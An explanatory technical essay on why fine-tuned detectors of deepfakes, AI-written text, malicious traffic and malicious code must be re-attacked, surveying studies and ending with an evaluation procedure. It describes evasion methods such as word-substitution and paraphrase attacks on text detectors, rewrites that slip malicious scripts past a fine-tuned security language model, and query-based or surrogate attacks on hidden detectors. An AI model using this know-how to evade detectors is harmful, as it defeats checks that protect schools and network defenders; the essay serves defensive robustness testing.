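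A model can be fairly robust and still do much worse on new adversarial examples than on old ones. Mądry and colleagues used min-max training on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 86.0% on adversarial examples built against a version of the same network with ordinary training, and 50.0% on examples built against the network itself. Someone who tested it only on the adversarial examples built against the ordinary version would have concluded that the attack hardly worked any more.

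### An example with four numbers

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a detector takes four numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It flags the input if the total is positive. The fake input is $x = (0.4,\, 0.2,\, 0,\, 0)$, and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.2.

The original detector $f_0$ has weights $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. It gives the fake a score of 0.6 and flags it. The attacker lowers every number in the fake by 0.2, producing $(0.2,\, 0,\, -0.2,\, -0.2)$. This lowers the score to $-0.2$, so the fake passes.

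The developers fine-tune on this example with its correct label. Suppose they end up with $f_1$, whose weights are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. On the stored example it computes

$$0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6,$$

the same score as for the untouched fake. The third and fourth weights have changed sign, so the old changes to those numbers now push the score up. But the attacker who reruns the search on $f_1$ will lower the first two numbers and raise the last two. The result is $(0.2,\, 0,\, 0.2,\, 0.2)$, with a score of

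$$0.2 + 0 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.2.$$

The fake passes again, by exactly the same margin as before.

Fine-tuning could also have led to $f_2$, with weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. $f_2$ gives the stored example a score of 0.2. A new attack can lower the first two numbers, but changing the other two has no effect on the score, so 0.2 is also the worst case.

| Detector | Weights | Untouched fake | Stored example, built on $f_0$ | New example, built on the detector itself |
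|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| $f_1$ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| $f_2$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both fine-tuned detectors pass the stored-example test, and $f_1$ gets the higher score, so a team that used the test to choose between them would pick the one that is still broken. Only the re-attack shows which one that is. The fine-tuning moved the weak spot, because the new example that fools $f_1$ would score 0.6 on the old $f_0$, which would have caught it.

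The same reasoning gives a general condition for linear detectors. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$ and the budget $\epsilon$ per coordinate. Moving coordinate $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i \delta_i$, so the most the attacker can take off with that coordinate is $\epsilon |w_i|$, by moving it the full distance against the sign of its weight. The coordinates don't interact, so the attacker can do this to all of them at once. The input therefore stays flagged under every permitted change exactly when

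$$w \cdot x + b \;>\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For $f_0$ and $f_1$, the right-hand side is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, more than the score of 0.6. For $f_2$, it is 0.4. Changing the sign of a weight doesn't change the right-hand side, so $f_1$ gained no robustness.

Dividing the score by $\sum_i |w_i|$ gives the smallest budget at which the attack works, which is 0.15 for $f_0$ and $f_1$ and 0.3 for $f_2$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same quantity in an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier. Images are so vulnerable because the sum has many terms. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and tiny shifts in all of them can add up to a large change in the score.

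### From four numbers to neural detectors

Neural detectors are not linear, and nobody has an equally simple formula for them, but the lower bound holds for any detector. It is less clear why fine-tuning so often produces a detector like $f_1$, and the explanations are a mixture of theorems, measurements and guesses.

One explanation is that there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. Suppose developers train and test a linear detector with $d$ weights on fewer than $d$ inputs in total. Then there is a nonzero direction $v$ with $v \cdot x = 0$ for every one of those inputs. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the weights leaves all the scores unchanged, but a large enough multiple makes $\sum_i |w_i|$ arbitrarily large. A detector can therefore get perfect results on the stored examples and have hardly any robustness. The fixed set mentioned earlier has 6,000 adversarial images, far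 fewer than the 150,528 numbers in each image. This argument doesn't show that training will find such bad weights, only that the test could not reveal them.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple model of data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections, and they conjecture that it explains part of the difficulty of training robust classifiers. The size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many adversarial examples a deepfake detector would need. The theorem also applies to min-max training, which can leave a network much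 more robust on its training images than on new ones.

A related explanation is that fine-tuning moves the decision boundary only near the training examples. This can again be proved for linear detectors. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs, $f_1$ keeps the weights of $f_0$ and their weaknesses. For neural detectors this is a conjecture, though some measurements fit it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points within the budget around a single image. The searches ended at many different adversarial inputs, which were about as far apart as random points would be and nearly all equally harmful. A stored collection usually contains only one of these per image.

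The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, however, cite a study that found only about 50 independent directions in which an adversarial change worked. If changes worked only in those directions, a modest set of examples might cover most of them. But some successful changes in the 2017 experiments even pointed against the gradient, which suggests that other directions work too.

Fine-tuning also gives uneven protection against attacks that rewrite an input without any search. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), written for a contest on detecting AI text, tested which evasions still work after a detector is fine-tuned on the previous year's. The old method stopped working and even made the text easier to catch, but text in a style outside the training data still had an escape rate of 0.65. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned a model called Laya on its 2,818 original training rows plus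 761 attacked ones, and a control on the original rows plus 761 duplicates. Training on character noise lowered that attack's success by only 5.8 percentage points compared with the control. Training on any single kind of attack changed the success of attacks on descriptions by at most 0.6 points.

The detector may also have learned the attack's signature instead of the property it is supposed to detect. $f_1$ did this when it learned to count negative values in the last two places, a trace of the old attack, as signs of a fake. Real networks do this too. When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those examples, an effect known as label leaking. They did badly on natural images and had no robustness against PGD. The researchers attribute the overfitting to the narrow range of examples that a one-step attack produces.

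It is harder to show that a detector has learned what an attack looks like when nobody controlled its training to test for this. Simple paraphrasing can make AI text easier to catch. Cheng and colleagues observed this with RADAR, which had been adversarially trained against paraphrasing. We would expect this result if RADAR had learned what paraphrasing looks like, but it isn't proof.

Finally, the attack used in training may be weaker than the one used later. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows formally that training on one-step examples has a degenerate solution. A one-step attack relies on the loss being roughly linear near the input. The network can satisfy the training objective by curving the loss so that the single step misses adversarial examples that an attack with more steps can still find. This is a case of gradient masking. In the paper's experiments, models trained this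 way resisted one-step attacks but were fooled by other attacks.

Min-max training can also fail, because in practice it replaces the true maximum with whatever its attack finds. If that attack doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, the model won't resist a stronger one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, list this among the recurring faults in thirteen defences they broke. Many combinations of a defence with adversarial training turned out less robust than adversarial training alone.

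### Fine-tuning can add weak spots of its own

All this assumes that the weakness was already in $f_0$, but sometimes fine-tuning creates one. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares Foundation-Sec, a language model fine-tuned for security work, with Llama 3.1, the general model it came from. Both judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, were malicious.

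The fine-tuning had worked by the usual measure. On 74 matched pairs of scripts, Foundation-Sec was right 100% of the time and Llama 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to look different and checked that they still did the same thing. The rewrites fell into three groups, from simple substitutions to more elaborate reconstructions and changes of letter case.

| Group of rewrites | Missed by Llama | Missed by Foundation-Sec |
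|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions | 0 of 44 | 6 of 44 |
| Reconstructions | 0 of 46 | 4 of 46 |
| Changes of case | 0 of 63 | 9 of 63 |

Fetterman thinks the attack worked again because the fine-tuned model had come to rely on the usual wording of certain commands. When one test removed the wording of a common command from the model's internal representation of each script, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, as expected, but Foundation-Sec became more confident. In the misses that Fetterman examined most closely, the evidence of malice was still in the network, but later layers reversed its effect.

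Foundation-Sec also had a smaller average margin between "malicious" and "benign" than Llama (3.75 against 8.15), despite its better accuracy. This resembles the linear condition, where the size of the score matters as well as whether the answer is correct. A prompt telling the model to judge a script's overall purpose fixed the misses on one command, but on 43 of the rewrites that changed letter case, misses rose from 5 to 12.

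The study tested a single pair of models. The fine-tuning used ordinary security material with no adversarial examples, and the rewrites came from a fixed list instead of a search. All 19 misses fell into six small groups of four to six scripts, and Fetterman warns against treating them as real-world rates. Still, the study shows that fine-tuning can raise a detector's accuracy while creating a new way to evade it. Adversarial fine-tuning could do the same if the adversarial examples share some surface feature that the detector can learn to rely on.

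### Hiding the parameters does not remove the problem

An attacker can rerun the search even if the company keeps the parameters of $f_1$ private, because the detector's answers provide information about them. In the four-number example, five scores are enough. The attacker submits the fake, then submits it four more times, slightly changing a different number each time. Each score's difference from the first, divided by the size of the change, is one of the weights.

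Attacking a neural detector takes many more queries, but the same principle applies. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing scores at nearby inputs, to attack a CIFAR-10 network with min-max training. A gradient attack with full access reduced the network's accuracy to 47%, and SPSA reduced it to 51% using scores alone. SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than using the gradients, so limiting queries does make the attack harder.

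An attacker can also train a fresh surrogate. In the experiment where the old examples left accuracy at 86.0% and direct attack left it at 50.0%, examples built on a separate network left it at 64.2%. They did much more damage than the old examples because that network had gone through the same min-max training as the target, from a different starting point. The surrogate also had the same design and training data as the target, which few attackers could arrange.

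Results from detectors of vulnerable code are mixed. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* tested commercial models available only through an interface, using attack strings optimised on an open model. GPT-4o missed 87.00% of the vulnerabilities it had caught before when the code was altered in at least one of five ways, and GPT-5-mini missed 44.04%. For one kind of change to code aimed at an open 32-billion-parameter model, strings optimised on the best surrogate model worked on 26.94% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 92.60% for strings optimised on the target model itself. Keeping a model secret can clearly lower an attacker's success. However, in the paraphrasing experiments of Cheng and colleagues, an attack guided by any of the trained detectors they considered could evade any of the deployed ones.

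Besides, whatever protection secrecy gives to $f_1$ it also gave to $f_0$. It can't be counted as something that the fine-tuning achieved.

### When fine-tuning does help

For a linear detector, fine-tuning helps when it raises the score relative to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The detector $f_2$ manages this by dropping two weights. The fake has zeros in those places, so the weights added nothing to its score, yet they accounted for half of what the attacker could take away. Min-max training on this input would push the same way. With no constant term, the worst-case score is

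$$\sum_i \left(w_i x_i - \epsilon |w_i|\right),$$

and for the third and fourth coordinates that comes to $-0.2|w_i|$, which is highest at zero. The score on the stored example is $0.2w_1 - 0.2w_3 - 0.2w_4$. It goes on rising as $w_3$ and $w_4$ become more negative.

On their way from positive to negative, those weights pass through zero, so fixed examples can help for a while. Gradient descent on the stored example alone adds multiples of $(0.2,\, 0,\, -0.2,\, -0.2)$ to the weights of $f_0$. (Genuine inputs in the training data would restrain this somewhat.)

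| Training so far | Weights | Score on the stored example | Score after a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Some | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Much more | (5, 1, −3, −3) | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The stored score improves throughout, and gives no warning that the real gain has come and gone.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that real networks can benefit from fixed examples too. They fine-tuned small image classifiers for five passes over a single set of DeepFool examples, then ran DeepFool again. The smallest change that fooled the networks grew by about 50% for handwritten digits and about 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, though changes of only 2.3% of the image's size had been enough to fool that network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes made the networks easier to fool. The researchers suspect that FGSM's changes were too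 large, and magnifying DeepFool's changes before training also reduced robustness.

Fine-tuning can improve robustness more when new adversarial examples are generated as the parameters change. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) fine-tuned a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier this way for ten epochs, using PGD examples. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 51.7%, compared with 0.00% for a similar network without adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was 88.15%, compared with 95.01%. Starting from an existing model therefore doesn't in itself prevent robustness. Fine-tuning has succeeded for a given fake if every permitted change now leaves its score above the threshold, as it does for $f_2$.

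## What happened in experiments that ran the attack again

### Ten rounds against a text detector

For their ten rounds of attacking and fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of CheckGPT, a detector of ChatGPT-written text, and gave their attack full access to it. They split 90,000 texts into ten equal parts, one for each round. In each round, the attack used the current version of the detector to find word replacements that would make machine-written texts pass as human. The researchers kept 1,800 of the resulting texts out of the training data and used them to measure how well that version had held up. The figures from the second round on therefore come from re-attacking a detector that had already been fine-tuned.

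| Round | Rounds of fine-tuning so far | Attacked machine texts caught | Relative loss of accuracy on machine texts | Human texts flagged (calculated) | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.44% | 99.56% | 2% | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.69% | 98.30% | 8% | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.79% | 95.21% | 8% | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 32.61% | 67.35% | 7% | 26 |
| 5 | 4 | 58.91% | 40.83% | 7% | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 78.27% | 21.29% | 12% | 32 |
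| 7 | 6 | 87.09% | 12.53% | 10% | 33 |
| 8 | 7 | 90.23% | 9.47% | 10% | 33 |
| 9 | 8 | 87.25% | 12.19% | 6% | 33 |
| 10 | 9 | 85.06% | 14.85% | 11% | 32 |

The relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. It is close to an attack success rate here, because every version caught more than 99% of unaltered machine texts.

One round of fine-tuning barely improved the detector's robustness. The second version had trained on thousands of texts from this attack, but a new run of the attack still removed 98.30% of its accuracy. The only sign of progress was that the attack took longer, 15 seconds per text instead of 9. By the third round, the time per text had more than doubled, but the attack still worked almost every time, so fine-tuning slowed the attack before it made the detector harder to fool.

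Many rounds made the detector much harder to attack. By the eighth, the attack reduced its accuracy by only 9.47% and took more than three times as long as at the start. Zhou and colleagues put the turning point at about seven rounds, or 50,000 adversarial examples. After that the gains stopped, and by the tenth round the loss had risen back to 14.85%. Each test contained only about 900 machine texts, but chance alone would rarely produce a five-point difference. Zhou and colleagues call the final detector impractical because it still classifies more than a tenth of the altered texts as human.

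The rise in false positives is another reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues don't report false positives for the ten rounds, but a reader can calculate them. The AUC in their tables is the average of the accuracy on human texts and the accuracy on machine texts, so doubling the AUC and subtracting the accuracy on machine texts gives the accuracy on human texts. In their other experiments, this method gives the same accuracy on human texts for every attack, as expected, because the attacks don't change human texts. By this calculation, the original detector flagged about 2% of human texts and the later versions flagged between 6% and 12%. A false positive rate near 10% would be too high for most schools.

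But between the second and fifth rounds, the share of attacked machine texts caught rose from 1.69% to 58.91%, while the share of human texts flagged stayed at 7% or 8%. A general increase in flagging therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The experiment doesn't show why the later rounds worked. Each round added more examples and generated them by attacking a newer detector. To separate these causes, Zhou and colleagues would have had to fine-tune another copy of the original detector on 50,000 examples built only against the original, then attack that copy. They used the same attack throughout, so the later rounds' figures measure resistance to that attack only.

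### Stored and new examples side by side

In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo (2020) tested successive versions of a network traffic detector both on examples built against earlier versions and on examples built against the version being tested. The two sets of results can be compared directly, which the text experiment does not allow.

The detector looked for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware on an infected computer and the server that directs it. It classified each connection using 86 measurements, such as duration and number of packets, and missed 2.7% of malicious connections before the attack. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, raised that share to 95.0% when allowed to change every measurement by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

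Novo then went through five rounds of attacking the detector and training a new version, and tried three ways of composing the training set. All three included the ordinary harmless connections. They differed in which malicious ones they added:

- **Latest only:** the adversarial examples from the latest round, without the original malicious connections.
- **Original plus latest:** the original malicious connections and the adversarial examples from the latest round.
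- **Original plus all:** the original malicious connections and the adversarial examples from every round so far.

The table gives the share of malicious connections each version missed. In each cell, the first number is for examples built against the previous version, and the second is for examples built against the version being tested.

| Rounds of training | Latest only | Original plus latest | Original plus all |
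|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% / 93.1% | 0.1% / 90.2% | 0.2% / 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.2% / 59.7% | 0.1% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% / 91.7% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.1% / 32.9% | 0.0% / 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% / not run | 0.2% / not run | 0.0% / not run |

After one round, every version missed almost none of the stored examples and at least 90% of the new ones. A developer who stopped there and tested only on stored examples would have reported that the miss rate fell from 95.0% to 0.1% or 0.2%, even though the detector was about as easy to fool as before. The miss rate on stored examples doesn't track later progress either, since it stays between 0.0% and 0.2% whether the new attack succeeds every time or hardly ever.

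The second and third recipes are identical in the first round, because there is only one batch of examples to keep. The gap between 90.2% and 99.5% must therefore come from random variation in training, so differences of a few points elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

From the second round on, the detector trained only on the latest examples missed at least 99.8% of unaltered malicious connections. It had seen none of these in training, and it apparently learned to identify malicious connections by the marks of the latest attack. It still scored perfectly or almost perfectly on the stored examples.

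Putting the original malicious connections back into the training set solved that problem, but the detector became worse at detecting old attacks. After three rounds it missed 85.4% of the examples from the first attack, although the versions after one and two rounds had caught almost all of them. After five rounds it still missed 18.4% of the examples from the first attack and 55.3% of those from the second. No version trained this way withstood the examples from all five rounds. Novo describes the result as a level playing field, in which success depends on which round's detector faces which round's attack.

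The forgotten examples also show that one result in the table overstates the detector's robustness. The new attack on the third version succeeded only 8.9% of the time, yet the old examples from the first round fooled the same version 85.4% of the time. Both sets of examples came from the same attack with the same limit on the size of the changes. Changes within the limit could therefore defeat the detector, but the one-step search failed to find them, so the 8.9% reflects the weakness of the search more than the strength of the detector.

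Keeping all the examples worked best. A new attack made the detector miss 0.5% of malicious connections after three rounds and 3.0% after four. Its highest miss rate on any of the five stored sets was the same in both cases. But the training set grows with every round, which Novo thinks may make this recipe impractical over many rounds. The final version was never attacked again, so its perfect score on the latest stored examples is weak evidence of robustness, like the other scores obtained without a new attack.

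These attacks also assumed that an attacker can freely change all 86 measurements, but real malware can't, and some measurements can only go up. When Novo allowed the attack only to lengthen connections, the original detector missed 35.5% of the malicious ones. When Novo lengthened connections in recordings of real traffic, the detector missed 26.1%. The rounds of re-attack used only the unrestricted attack, so they show how the training behaves rather than how often real malware would get through.

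### Fifty thousand images for a gain of 2.5 points

Rebuilding the examples in every round takes a lot of computing when the attack is slow. Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, studied an attack that takes about five minutes per image. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, or APT, uses an image generator to redraw a photograph with small, realistic changes, such as a different colour on a crab's tail, until a classifier names the wrong object. They attacked an ordinary image classifier, not a detector, but their experiment has the same design as the ones discussed here.

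Christensen and colleagues attacked 50,000 training images and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. They then ran the attack on 3,000 other images twice, once against the original classifier and once against the fine-tuned one. Accuracy under attack was 57.7% before fine-tuning and 60.2% after. The original classifier's accuracy on clean images was 77.1%.

The gain of 2.5 points is 75 images out of 3,000, and part of it could be chance. The comparison also leaves out the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on clean images, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from greater resistance to the attack and how much from a slightly better classifier. At five minutes each, the 50,000 training images would take almost six months to produce one at a time, though many can be produced in parallel.

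In the same experiment, fine-tuning on PGD images raised accuracy under a new PGD attack from 2.4% to 3.0%. Jeddi and colleagues rebuilt the PGD examples as the parameters changed during fine-tuning, and reached 51.7% under PGD. They used much smaller images and ten classes, so the gap doesn't show how much rebuilding the examples helped. But it is consistent with the traffic detector results, where fine-tuning on one fixed batch did little against a new attack.

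Fine-tuning against one attack also made another attack more effective. The classifier fine-tuned on PGD images scored 51.2% under a new APT attack, 6.5 points below the original classifier. Christensen and colleagues suspect that training on the two kinds of attack produces different kinds of robustness. Fine-tuning on APT, PGD and a third attack together left accuracy under APT at 56.5%, also slightly below the original.

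### A detector of adversarial images

Some detectors are built to detect adversarial examples. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that runs alongside an image classifier and monitors the signals in its inner layers. It treats the sequence of layers like the words of a sentence and classifies the sequence as clean or adversarial, much as a sentiment analysis program classifies a review as positive or negative.

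The detector's first training images came from PGD attacks that targeted only the classifier. Its AUC was at least 99.7% on images of that kind with a budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues then gave PGD access to the detector as well. The attack alternated between steps that increased the classifier's error and steps that made the detector more likely to label the image clean. The share of adversarial images that the detector caught fell to 50.67%. They trained it further on newly generated adversarial images, and after five passes it caught 95.74%.

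Wang and colleagues don't say when they built the images behind each figure, so whether they attacked the detector again to obtain the 95.74% has to be inferred. They do report the share of images that fooled the classifier, which was 58.67%, 60.20%, 62.10%, 61.38% and 60.77% in successive passes. The classifier presumably stayed the same throughout, so a single stored set would have given the same share every time. The images were therefore probably new in each pass. They may still have come from an attack on the detector as it was just before the pass, in which case the 95.74% would come from a test on very recent stored examples.

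A second attack makes the result more convincing. Wang and colleagues took the detector after its five passes and attacked it with a version of PGD that combined two aims in every step, fooling the classifier and escaping the detector. A weight set how much the second aim counted. The detector caught between 93.04% and 98.94% of the images, depending on the weight. One of the six settings gave the detector no weight, so its 98.12% isn't a re-attack result. The lowest figure, 93.04%, came from the setting that aimed only to escape the detector. Few of those images would have been useful to an attacker, because only 7.69% of them fooled the classifier.

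An attacker needs an image that both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. The tables give the two rates separately, so they don't show how often the same image did both.

The fall to 50.67% also makes the initial damage look worse than it was. The detector's AUC under that attack was still 0.90, so it usually gave adversarial images higher scores than clean ones. Many adversarial images scored just below the threshold, and lowering it would have caught some of them but also produced more false positives. Training raised the AUC to 0.99, so it did more than shift the threshold, but the improvement was smaller than it looks from the jump from 50.67% to 95.74%.

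### Training the attacker as well

In the experiments so far, the detector was trained while the attack's method stayed the same. Two projects on AI-written text instead train an attacker alongside the detector, an approach similar to min-max training. Because the attacker keeps changing, it should be harder for the detector to rely on recognising one attack's patterns. Testing whether this worked requires running a new attack against the finished detector with its parameters frozen.

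Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a system called GREATER in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. Its attacker can query the detector for a verdict but can't see its parameters. The attacker uses a separate open model to estimate which words matter most, replaces some of them, then restores any word that didn't need replacing. Each training step updates both the attacker and the detector, and training makes six passes through the data.

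Li and colleagues attacked the finished detector with the same attacker it had been trained against. The attack succeeded on 46.08% of the machine texts that the detector had caught beforehand, compared with 96.58% for a detector of the same design without this training. The average number of queries tripled, from 63 to 191. Against the best of nine other defences, the same attacker succeeded 62.17% of the time.

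The paper's headline figure is much lower, an average attack success rate of 5.53%. That average covers seventeen kinds of attack, eleven of which never consult the detector under test, including back-and-forth edits of letters, paraphrasing, and prompts that ask a language model to write differently. The average is a fair summary of those conditions, but it is a poor measure of how often someone would succeed by searching for a weakness in this particular detector. The 46.08% figure is more relevant to that case.

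Five attacks from other researchers also searched the detector. One of them, TextFooler, succeeded 72.29% of the time against the ordinary detector and 6.11% against the GREATER detector. The other four succeeded between 5.09% and 5.91% of the time against GREATER. The paper reports a different average number of queries for each defence (for TextFooler, 691 against the ordinary detector and 1,397 against GREATER), which shows that Li and colleagues ran a new search on each detector instead of reusing old texts. This is a strong form of other-attack test, but a developer who had tried only these five attacks would have put the success rate at about 6%, and a sixth attack raised it to 46%.

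Even the 46.08% success rate may be too low, because Li and colleagues used the attacker as it stood at the end of the joint training. An opponent could freeze the finished detector and keep training the attacker against it alone, which might raise the rate further. The attacker's success rate against the ordinary detector rose from 77.04% after one pass of training to 96.58% after six.

They also ran something close to the control that the ten-round experiment lacked. They trained one detector on a fixed set of adversarial texts and another on texts that the attacker kept rebuilding. They tested both with DIPPER, a paraphraser that doesn't consult the detector. The table shows how often DIPPER succeeded after each pass of training.

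| Adversarial texts in training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes | 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 59.04% | 52.17% | 45.52% | 40.17% | 34.52% | 34.08% |
| Rebuilt | 57.64% | 46.08% | 21.85% | 10.28% | 4.77% | 3.45% |

After one pass, the rebuilt and fixed texts gave almost the same results, but after six the rebuilt texts had a tenfold advantage. The fixed texts still helped compared with the ordinary detector, against which DIPPER succeeded 70.58% of the time. The advantage of rebuilt texts supports the idea that keeping the examples current matters, and not only their number. However, the comparison doesn't answer the question here, because it doesn't include a new search against the detector trained on fixed texts.

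Training against a stronger attacker also helped. When Li and colleagues raised the attacker's query limit during training from the lowest setting to the highest, DIPPER's success rate against the finished detector fell from 10.80% to 3.45%.

*Fight Poison with Poison* describes REACT, a system for settings with only 32 to 256 labelled training texts. Its attacker is a language model that rewrites a passage after seeing two examples, the texts that a stand-in detector currently rates most human and most machine-made. The stand-in is trained on the real detector's outputs. After three ordinary passes through the data, the attacker and detector train together for three more.

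The finished detector was then tested against four attacks: filling in masked words, paraphrasing with DIPPER, translating into German and back, and rewriting by a large language model given three pairs of machine and human texts to imitate. On average, the attacks succeeded on 10.04% of the machine texts the detector had caught before the attacks, compared with 21.36% for an ordinary detector.

None of the four attacks uses the detector, and REACT's own attacker isn't among them, so the 10.04% comes from an other-attack test. It is a reasonable estimate for users who run their text through a general-purpose rewriting tool. The test gives no figure for an opponent who searches the finished detector for weaknesses, and the 46.08% for GREATER is a reason not to assume that figure would be low.

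One of the paper's side experiments suggests that training with a weak attacker can make a detector easier to fool. The weaker attacker received only a plain instruction to rewrite the text, with no examples. On RAID, a collection of AI-written and human texts (unrelated to the image benchmark of the same name), with 256 training texts, the four attacks succeeded 61.65% of the time against the detector trained with this attacker, compared with 28.51% against a detector with no adversarial training and 20.07% against the full system. On the other three collections, training with the weaker attacker usually still helped.

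The paper also trained several earlier detectors, including GREATER, on only 64 texts from RAID. All of them performed close to chance against the attack in which a large language model imitates human texts. Joint training with an attacker therefore doesn't guarantee robustness when training data is scarce, even against an attack that doesn't use the detector.

### The results together

The table collects the main results. "Current detector" means that the attack consulted the same version that then judged the examples.

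| Study | Detector | Training before the test | Source of the test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AI-written text | 1 round | Current detector | 98.30% relative loss of accuracy (99.56% before fine-tuning) |
| Zhou and colleagues | AI-written text | 9 rounds | Current detector | 14.85% relative loss of accuracy |
| Novo, original plus latest examples | Malicious traffic | 4 rounds | Current detector | 32.9% of malicious connections missed (95.0% before) |
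| Novo, original plus all examples | Malicious traffic | 4 rounds | Current detector | 3.0% of malicious connections missed (95.0% before) |
| Christensen and colleagues | Image classifier | 1 round on a fixed set | Current classifier | 60.2% accuracy (57.7% before) |
| Wang and colleagues, first attack | Adversarial images | 5 passes | Probably a very recent version | 95.74% of adversarial images caught (50.67% before) |
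| Wang and colleagues, second attack | Adversarial images | 5 passes | Current detector, in five of six settings | 93.04% to 98.94% caught |
| Li and colleagues | AI-written text | 6 passes with an attacker | Current detector | 46.08% attack success (96.58% without this training) |
| *Fight Poison with Poison* | AI-written text | 3 passes with an attacker | None: the attacks consult no version | 10.04% attack success (21.36% without this training) |

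Ranking the detectors by these rates would be a mistake because the rates have different denominators. Novo counts all malicious connections, including those the detector would have missed without an attack, while Li and colleagues count only texts that their detector caught before the attack. Wang and colleagues count altered images whether or not they fooled the classifier. The limits on the attacks also differ. One is a share of the words in a text, another is a distance on a scale of traffic measurements, and the third is a cap on each pixel.

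The attacks also differ in strength, even when the task is the same. The table shows a attack success rate of 14.85% for the text detector of Zhou and colleagues and 46.08% for GREATER, but the first detector may have faced a weaker attack. Li and colleagues tried both attacks on the same ordinary detector, without queries to it. The attack from Zhou and colleagues' ten-round experiment succeeded 30.00% of the time, and GREATER's attacker succeeded 69.11% of the time.

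## How to re-attack a fine-tuned detector

The experiments described so far are hard to compare because they use different budgets, denominators and attacks. A team that fine-tunes its own detector can choose all three in advance.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the threat model and the budget before training. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment could refute a claim of robustness or almost any experiment would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists details to settle, such as whether the attacker can query the detector and what kind of answer comes back. A team that picks the budget after seeing the results can always find one small enough for the detector to pass.

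2. Set aside test inputs that neither the fine-tuning nor the tuning of the attacks will use. Attacks have settings too, and some attacks are themselves trained models. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, trained a program to alter malware until a detector passed it. They used 4,000 files for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 others for testing.

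3. Freeze $f_1$, including any step that cleans inputs before scoring. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, found that replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones raised Binoculars' detection rate on texts with such letters from 4.2% to 56.3%. The detector with the cleaning step is therefore a different target from the detector without it. If the results lead to more training, the new version needs its own re-attack.

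4. Set the threshold of $f_1$ on clean data, at a stated false-positive rate.

5. Run every original attack on $f_0$ and again on $f_1$, with the same test inputs and budget. Keep the files from the run on $f_0$, because they can serve as the stored-example test. (The files used in fine-tuning can't, because $f_1$ has already seen them.)

6. Run attacks that played no part in the fine-tuning, also with $f_1$ as the source. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing only with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness, and that nearly identical attacks add little. The new attacks should therefore make a different kind of change. Sai Teja (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, found that an adversarially trained text detector coped with syntactic noise but caught only 48.8% of AI texts under semantic attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

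### Setting the threshold

Fine-tuning can shift all of a detector's scores, so the old threshold may give a different false-positive rate. If $f_1$ flags more inputs of every kind, it will catch more attacked fakes without being any better at telling them from genuine inputs. Each detector in the comparison therefore needs its own threshold, set so that all of them have the same false-positive rate.

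A default threshold of 0.5 does not give different detectors the same false-positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces rates for eight text detectors at that threshold, ranging from 0.00% to 99.3%.

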